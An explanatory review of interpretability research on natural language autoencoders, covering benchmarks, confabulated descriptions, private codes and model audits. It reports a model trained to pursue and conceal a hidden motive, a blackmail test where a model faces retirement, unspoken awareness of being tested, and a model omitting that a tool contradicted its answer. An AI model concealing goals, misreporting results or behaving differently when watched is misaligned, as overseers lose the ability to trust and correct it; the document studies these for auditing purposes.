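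In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function containing the line "Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The variable names caused the mistake. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

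Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only clear cases, counting a claim as true if the frequency changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought each one worth testing.

Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.810 when it could also question an activation oracle, 0.808 when it also had NLA descriptions, and 0.812 when it also had labelled sparse autoencoder features. Changing the number of queries or tokens made no clear difference. GPT-5.5 gained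 nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA. The tools also didn't help when the claims were about Qwen3-8B.

### Why the descriptions did not help

Knowing that the parameter names were causing the mistake would help a reader predict the effect of renaming them. NLA descriptions often mentioned both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

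The descriptions did influence individual predictions. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The NLA descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. Opus therefore assigned a lower probability to Gemma changing its recommendation if told that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The recommendation did not change.

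In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a famous name and that changing the default would not matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. Gemma may still have represented the idea of famous streamers, so the descriptions could have been true of its state while misleading Opus about the cause.

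CHIVE is also a hard test for these tools because the causes it tests for are in the prompt, where a capable reader can often find them. Verbalizers have done better with models fine-tuned to keep a secret, where a word that appears nowhere in the conversation stands out. The researchers also barred the predictors from intervening on the target, because that would amount to running the experiment. As a result, nobody knows the highest score a tool could achieve. The researchers treat the test as a stand-in for cases where no such experiment is possible, and think failing it is a bad sign for those cases.

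Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs help in suggesting hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had doubted that anyone would think to ask whether Claude represented a user as Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from that work to older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five possible explanations each time. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Someone would also still have to find out which guess was right, and the tools did not help with that task in CHIVE.

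### What models can say about themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used their claims to test for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each to predict its own behaviour and the other's, using the same amount of data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models when they predicted the effect of a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear on such varied questions. The difference could also come from the tasks, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without its hint, but in CHIVE it reads only a description of the edit and has to imagine the new prompt.

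The later paper *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. On held-out tests, such as detecting flattery or false claims to have run code, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, well above the 0.684 and 0.647 of two larger models trained on the same data. However, an external model without this training scored 0.828 from the transcript alone, so the gap may partly reflect how poorly the two larger models did. An activation oracle scored 0.796, also below the external model.

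Models' ordinary explanations of their answers can help with prediction too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with explanations. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, differing in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

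(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of the remaining error that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. The models' own explanations gave gains of 11% to 37%. These explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge.

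These explanations often state a rule, such as that a patient's age raised the estimated risk, and NLA descriptions usually lacked that kind of connection. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

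The two studies are hard to compare because Mayne and colleagues used structured cases with few features and mostly weaker predictors than Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of the behaviours in CHIVE. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

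## Does good reconstruction show that a description is true?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) scores each description by how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a good score doesn't show that the description is true, because a description can identify an activation while misdescribing what that activation does.

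### Picking out an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two clauses: the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, because it roughly specifies which vector the reconstructor should produce, while the second is a claim about the process.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole description gives a squared error of 0.20. If the first clause contains everything the reconstructor needs, deleting the second leaves the error unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might raise the error to 0.22. But a different false claim, that the model is imitating a customer-service script, might leave it at 0.20, because those words are also associated with apologies. The score depends only on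 how much each version changes the reconstruction.

One reply is that words about a state's role can change the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description, the reconstructed activation changed enough to alter the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say that a word improves the score because of how it changes the reconstruction, not because it is true.

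This answer seems too hasty for claims about the state itself. If an activation encodes an intention to soften bad news, a description that gives a different intention will often lead to a worse reconstruction, so training should discourage it to some extent. The argument is much stronger for claims about what the model does with the state afterwards. Suppose an NLA describes layer 40 of a 60-layer model, and somebody alters layers 41 to 60 so that they ignore whatever layer 40 encodes about bad news. The activations at layer 40 stay the same on any given text, because they don't depend on later layers. Every description therefore gets the same reconstruction score as before, including one that says this state makes the model soften its reply, even though that claim is now false.

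Šekrst and Geld propose testing such clauses separately. A researcher would edit the clause and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the couplet experiment, and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. As with the reward experiment, though, the predicted change could come from the content of the edit.

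### Checking claims against the text

Researchers can directly measure the accuracy of claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and judge whether they were true. Claims about themes, such as that a text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal records, but the text discussed Korean historical records without naming that source.

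True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim made at the final token. Repetition is a sensible guide to truth because a detail invented at random is unlikely to appear several times. It works less well when the verbalizer has a consistent bias. For example, a verbalizer that tends to name the same king for any Joseon text will repeat that name at every token.

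Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns held on average but were noisy, so the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same order would appear if the score rewarded closeness to the text's subject, because true claims are usually closest. All the claims were about the input, so the test provides no evidence about claims like "deciding to soften bad news".

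False claims remained common in Anthropic's NLAs, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though we might expect training to reduce them if true claims help reconstruction more. One explanation is that training can leave a false claim in place as long as it doesn't make reconstruction worse, or if it comes with words that make reconstruction better.

### Does confabulation increase during training?

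In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek and colleagues report a less favourable trend. They used Anthropic's published method to train new NLAs for three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B). A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into claims and decided whether the source text supported each one, contradicted it or did neither.

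One source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of its activation correctly identified the topic as somebody's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then offered two other surnames. Errors like this were common. In the new NLAs, 78% to 84% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the figure was 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. These claims made up more than half of the text in all four.

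The same descriptions were informative. A reader model that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs chose the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 97% of the time. It also classified properties of the text, such as topic and tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. Descriptions with errors can still be informative because most of these questions don't depend on details such as the right surname.

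As the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose during training, so did what Lek and colleagues call the confabulation index. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. But the index also includes bad writing:

*I*(*t*) = ½ [*R*(*t*)/*R*(0) + *D*(*t*)/*D*(0)],

where *R* is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, *D* is the number of writing defects per description, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. *R* rose by at most 11 percentage points under ordinary training, while *D* rose by 0.7 to 1.0, to around 1.5. For example, if *R* rises from 70% to 80% and *D* from 0.7 to 1.5, the index rises to about 1.64, and nearly all of the increase comes from the writing.

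The disagreement with Anthropic's result is therefore smaller than it looks from the correlations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily, and they tracked false claims separately. The studies used different target models and judges, and the new NLAs learned from summaries written by a Qwen model instead of by Claude. Unsupported claims may rise for small open models but not for Claude.

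Michael Zhang and Alex Turner's experiment with deliberately false summaries is also evidence that implausible claims become more common in small models during reinforcement learning. Denamganaï reports that the share of claims judged plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during this training for the NLA that started from ordinary summaries. For the NLA that started from false summaries, the share rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

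All of these percentages come from comparing descriptions with the text, so a claim that is true only of the activation, as "rabbit" may have been in the couplet, can count against the NLA. Lek and colleagues avoid some such cases by leaving out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, but as a result their figures do not measure the accuracy of the claims investigators care about most.

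### Flipping claims one at a time

A claim is grounded if changing it makes the reconstruction worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how often this happens in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out the salient specific claims in each description, 1,517 in total, and another changed each one to a false alternative while leaving the other words alone. The score for a description *z* is

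*r*(*z*) = (cos θ − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where θ is the angle between the reconstruction and the activation, both measured from the average activation, and *c* is the average cosine for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The effect of a claim is the drop in the score after the flip, *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′), where *z*′ is the altered description.

The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims, or about 32, lowered the score by more than 0.05 when flipped. The figure was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. So the NLA reconstructed activations well from the descriptions, but flipping a specific claim rarely made the reconstruction much worse.

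The results also depended heavily on the quality of the edits. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote words around the target claim, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The final audit used an editor that made valid changes 99.3% of the time.

The 2% figure is a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control that used a topic known to be in the activation, reconstruction recovered it only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7%, but this estimate is rough because the control worked differently. Small effects are also hard to separate from noise, since edits that carry no signal can change the score by nearly 0.02. If a description states the same fact twice, flipping one statement may have little effect because the other remains.

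The audit also covers only specific claims. Changing one Korean king's name to another's leaves the theme intact, so the reconstructor still gets most of the information it uses. When Dingeto masked all the content words in the descriptions, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.04, whereas paraphrasing the descriptions lowered it only to 0.75. The score depends on the gist that the words convey together, and few individual details matter.

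This may be because the details are mostly missing from the activation. After correcting for chance, a linear probe on a single activation recovered specific facts from the input with about 6% accuracy and the input's gist with about 18%. The verbalizer could have picked up information that a linear probe misses, but the reconstructor, which was trained with it, did no better than the probe. If the activation doesn't contain the name of the king and the verbalizer has learned to write several detailed paragraphs, any name it gives can only be a guess.

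Dingeto also tried training the verbalizer to make grounded claims. The training reward rose, but a separate audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly learned to structure its sentences in ways that changed what the reward counted. Sampling five descriptions and letting a judge with access to the truth choose the best one reduced false claims only from 75% to 69%.

### True descriptions and close rivals

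An NLA's descriptions are very good at distinguishing one activation from another. Denamganaï reports that descriptions from Chalnev's similar system retrieved the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the system could convert activations to text and back, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than the verbalizer did.

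Denamganaï's draft paper tests whether the same information can separate a true description from a false one, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real chatbot conversations. The reconstructor turns each candidate description into a vector, and the description whose vector is closer to the real activation counts as the true one. The reconstructor has two advantages over a human reader, because it was trained alongside the verbalizer and its output can be compared with the activation itself.

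The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model alter a single claim in the right description. In one case, it only changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the judge may have been doing no better than chance.

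The angles explain why the judge found this so hard. The reconstruction from the original description was already about 22 degrees away from the activation, and changing one token moved it by only about 1.6 degrees. The movement was also almost at right angles to the existing error. For small angles, we can estimate the new error with Pythagoras's theorem:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06.

The false word therefore adds about 0.06 degrees, which matches the average Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Paraphrases that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees on average. The judge thus penalised rewording a true description more than making it false with almost no change in wording.

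The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. That is doubtful, since Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, changing "trademark" to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and a judge would have no reason to prefer the first. Such cases could pull the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor were good at recognising true claims. A better test would alter only claims that a reader had first checked against the conversation.

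Random word substitutions provide some evidence that the judge responded to meaning. The original beat six kinds of substitution 48% to 51% of the time, compared with 60.2% for alternatives whose meaning had changed. But the intervals overlap and the result comes from one checkpoint, so the evidence supports at most a weak preference for the original claims.

### Private codes

A false word might also help reconstruction because training has given it a private meaning shared by the verbalizer and reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially,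 but those changes also remove information.

Other tests on the released Qwen NLA gave similar results. Denamganaï measured how far a rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a share of the distance to another conversation's description. The median paraphrase by an outside model moved it by 2.1%, though one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%. Shuffling the words moved it by 15%, which Denamganaï attributes to a convention about word order. But English word order also carries ordinary meaning, so a reconstructor with no private code should also do worse on shuffled words.

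In another test that Denamganaï cites, Audrey Anurin gave descriptions from one model's verbalizer to a different model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equivalent to losing roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may come from conventions shared only by the original verbalizer and reconstructor, or the two models may represent different things.

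These checks would catch a code that relied on odd phrasing or punctuation, but they could miss one made of ordinary false statements. Suppose a pair has learned to use "market" for every story set in a forest. A paraphrase will mention a market and a French translation will contain "marché", so the reconstructor may still produce the vector for a forest.

Dingeto found codes of this sort in an artificial setting, where he trained small language models on stories made from a template so that he knew the correct content of each activation. Each story gives a name, a place and an object before the point where he recorded the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's description put her at a market with a mirror and added that she would go on to paint, but it still scored 0.94.

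Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, so the reconstruction depended on both false words. Changing the true name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. Changing "paint" lowered it by 0.14, even though the text had not yet mentioned the activity and the activation could not have contained it. That part of the sentence was carrying other information between the pair.

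Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To check that they were private, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never been given the pair's descriptions. The share of claims in the coded parts of the sentence that were grounded fell from 53% to 89% with the original reconstructor to between 8% and 23% with the new one. True claims remained grounded, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor were generally worse.

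These were tiny models with a rigid sentence format, and the audit of the Qwen NLA found more evidence of missing details than of codes. But Dingeto also found grounded false words after training an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. Of the audited words in that NLA's descriptions, 48% were grounded but only 6% were true. Testing large NLAs with an independent reconstructor would be more informative than testing them with more paraphrases.

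### Flow-NLA and the limits of a single guess

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and it actually points right, to (1, 0). Describing it as horizontal is correct and rules out half of the possibilities, but does not improve the expected reconstruction score.

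To see why, suppose that the reconstructor guesses right. Without the description, the squared distances to the four possible directions are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. With the description, only right and left remain, and their distances of 0 and 4 also average 2. In general, for vectors of length 1, the best achievable loss is

2 − 2‖**μ**‖,

where **μ** is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here the average is zero both before and after the description, so the true statement earns nothing.

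Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

**x** = *a* **h** + *b* **ε**,

where **h** is the activation, **ε** is random noise, and *a* and *b* set the mixture. In their example, *b* is 0.6 times *a*, and the noisy copy, divided by *a*, is (0.55, 0.5). That is about as close to up as to right. Without the description, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. If the reconstructor knows that the activation is horizontal, it can rule out up, and its best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), with an error of less than 0.01. The description now earns a reward for true but partial information.

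The reconstructor could recover the activation without reading the description if there were very little noise, and it would guess the average again if there were only noise. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of noise levels. In the example, the description raises the resulting reward by about ln 2, or 0.69, which is the information gained by halving the number of equally likely possibilities.

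Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with their own ordinary NLAs. The table shows how accurately a reader could classify the text from a description, the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted, and the number of writing defects per description.

| Target model | Training | Classification | Unsupported claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
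| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims in all three models without making the descriptions much less informative. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification improved for Gemma but got worse for the other two. Well over half of the claims were still unsupported, and that share stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the method mainly avoided the increase that ordinary training causes.

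The four directions show why partial information should be rewarded, but not why false claims should become less common. Flow-NLA still rewards anything that helps predict the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this could include unsupported wording. They also note differences between the runs that make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

### Training against rival descriptions

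Denamganaï proposes adding a reward for telling true descriptions from false ones. One standard way to do this is a hinge loss,

max(0, γ − *s*(true) + *s*(rival)),

where *s* is the score of each candidate and γ is the margin by which the true one should win. If the margin is 0.10 and the scores are 0.93 and 0.92, the loss is 0.09, and training will continue to push the scores apart. When the gap reaches 0.10, the loss is zero. Ordinary NLA training never makes this comparison, so it has no direct reason to make "trademark" score higher than "copyright".

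Nobody has tested the proposal, but the reconstructor's output seems to contain more information than the usual score uses. A small classifier trained on that output could tell original descriptions from superficially edited ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the cosine. Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on rival descriptions that make false claims, and the classifier may have learned to recognise edited text rather than false text.

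The method would also need descriptions known to be true. A language model could check claims about the text against the transcript. To check claims about a model's plans, researchers would need to create cases where they know the plan, which brings back the dependence on known answers that NLAs were meant to avoid.

### Training the target model to keep content readable

Dingeto's repair changes the target model instead of the NLA. The method, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds small linear classifiers that read one of the model's layers during training. Each must predict some content that the researchers have chosen, such as whether a particular word occurred recently. The training loss becomes

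*L* = *L*(next word) + *w* *L*(chosen content),

where *w* sets the importance of the second task. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read.

With the template stories, new probes could recover all of the chosen content, and next-word prediction loss rose by only 0.001. A new NLA trained on these activations stated the chosen content correctly almost every time. The private codes disappeared in all five runs. The verbalizer still invented the parts of the story that came after the activation, but the reconstruction did not depend on those parts.

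The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, where Dingeto chose 64 words to keep readable. New probes scored at least 0.97 on average at detecting these words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP (chance is 0.5). Any loss in next-word prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. But although probes could easily read the information, the new verbalizer still did not report it reliably. Only 44% to 46% of the audited words in its descriptions were true, up from about 6%.

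The probes were better at checking the verbalizer's claims than the verbalizer was at making them. A probe gave a true claim a higher score than a false one 96.5% of the time with RECAP and 82.3% without it. An investigator could therefore use probes to check the verbalizer's claims, but only for words that somebody had chosen in advance, which again requires the fixed list of concepts that free descriptions were supposed to replace.

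RECAP's gain also depends on continued training with the extra classifiers. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without them, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, but applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it. Keeping content readable does not make the model use it. When Dingeto replaced the activation that stored the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A probe could therefore confirm that a claim was true of a state that had almost no effect on what the model did.

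## What descriptions have found in model audits

A description with many false claims can still give useful leads to an auditor investigating a model for hidden or harmful behaviour. If one lead in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, the auditor finds a cause every ten hours on average, which may be much faster than searching a training corpus without knowing what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in roughly this way. They read descriptions for recurring themes, then look for independent confirmation. They found it in some of Anthropic's audits, but in others nobody had a way to check.

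### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model later replied in Russian, but the word doesn't seem to have caused the switch. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

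Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts for language names. In each transcript, the model had switched to a different language: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model began writing in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not naming languages at random.

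In the Russian case, the descriptions portrayed the user's first language as "really" Russian, on almost no evidence. The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data in which somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for traces of another language in English text. They later found training data of exactly this kind.

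This is good confirmation, because the data would have been there whatever the NLA wrote. Ideally, a test of whether the data caused the behaviour would retrain the model without it and check whether the switching stopped. It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed, since Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude models could often guess this cause from an account of the behaviour alone. In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving the answer 48 to a problem although its own written calculations gave 24. Before using the NLA, the researchers had already correctly suspected that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer.

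### An ignored tool result

While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from software tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that users could not see the tool's output, but it also instructed the model to report results accurately. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different result.

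The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

The researchers checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, before the tool had returned anything. The tool's result and the model's own both influenced the final answer, but the model's did so more. The graph therefore supports the claim that the model calculated an answer early. It doesn't settle what the mentions of deception meant, because a model could calculate an answer early and also intend to hide its disagreement with the tool.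 The absence of earlier mentions is evidence against such a plan only if the NLA's descriptions would have included one.

### A contest with a known answer

Successful cases don't show how often an NLA would miss a cause, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden motive.

The training began with invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

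The researchers used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the target model. They gave it different combinations of tools for talking to the target, reading NLA descriptions, inspecting sparse autoencoder features and searching the training data. The agent had to report the root cause of the target's behaviour and as many odd behaviours as it could find.

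Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to establish that the target had information about its biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study. Listing symptoms, such as chocolate in recipes, was not enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grading instructions until Opus's grades matched theirs, and then used those instructions for every run.

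The researchers also extended the instructions from an earlier version of the contest to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This is fair when they know the right answer, but it means an agent could win by citing a description that mentioned "known reward model biases". An auditor of an ordinary model would still have to check whether such a description was true.

### What helped the auditors win

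Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. At a success rate of 13%, five independent investigations would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one win. However, the auditor would have no grader to tell a winning report from the losing ones.

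NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data. They did not help when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, because these agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse than those with only the pretraining data because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. A better search strategy might therefore have removed some of the NLAs' advantage.

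Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help agents, whatever other tools the agents had. The autoencoders had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both the autoencoders and the NLAs on generic text. The NLAs helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

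The result also depended on the layer. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers had used that depth to evaluate their other NLAs, so an auditor without the earlier work could easily have chosen it.

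The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights had already been trained on the invented documents. On nine test prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?", its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the NLA eliciting the target's latent knowledge, but the name may have come from the verbalizer's own weights. One could test this by giving the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents. If the descriptions still named the study, the name would be coming from the verbalizer.

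The source matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the target learned in training, because the verbalizer inherited its memory from the target, but it matters a lot to the claim that the target was representing reward-model bias when it added the chocolate.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Recent models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and they may also suspect one without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but one of the NLA's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

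To measure such awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. A language model judged whether the description at each token showed awareness of an evaluation, and they counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did. The language model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

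One audit used seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. On ten of these 16, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten it never wrote that it suspected a test. The share of transcripts counted as aware was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations. Two of 50 internal coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

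The researchers used those two sessions, or 4%, as an approximate noise level. With only 50 sessions, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score slightly above 5% is weak evidence. The counting rule also magnifies rare events. If each description has an independent probability *q* of showing awareness, the share of transcripts that count is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰.

A *q* of 0.1% gives about 5%, and a *q* of 0.6% gives 26%. The SWE-bench figure could therefore come from signs of awareness in about one description in 170, or from frequent signs in a quarter of the transcripts.

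Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and do not claim the measure is calibrated. They recommend using scores only for comparisons, since a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. Sampling 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of this gap. But the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens next to where the model wrote it, so the NLA can miss awareness that the model openly expresses.

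### A belief about testing or a sign of artificial text

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when that belief should change. One check compared the measure in evaluations and in ordinary use.

They also steered the model by taking the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, then adding this vector at every layer. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the score and steering away lowered it. This happened even on multiple-choice tests where the model never mentioned an evaluation.

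Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts in 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A formal chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The score fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but object that this state may represent artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness of testing fit this interpretation. One was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known set of science questions. A model could recognise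 that style without concluding that it was being tested.

The steering result fits the objection less well, because the vector came from a statement about testing rather than from artificial-looking text. But adding the idea of a test to the activations should make a good verbalizer mention tests, whether or not the model had already represented its situation as a possible test.

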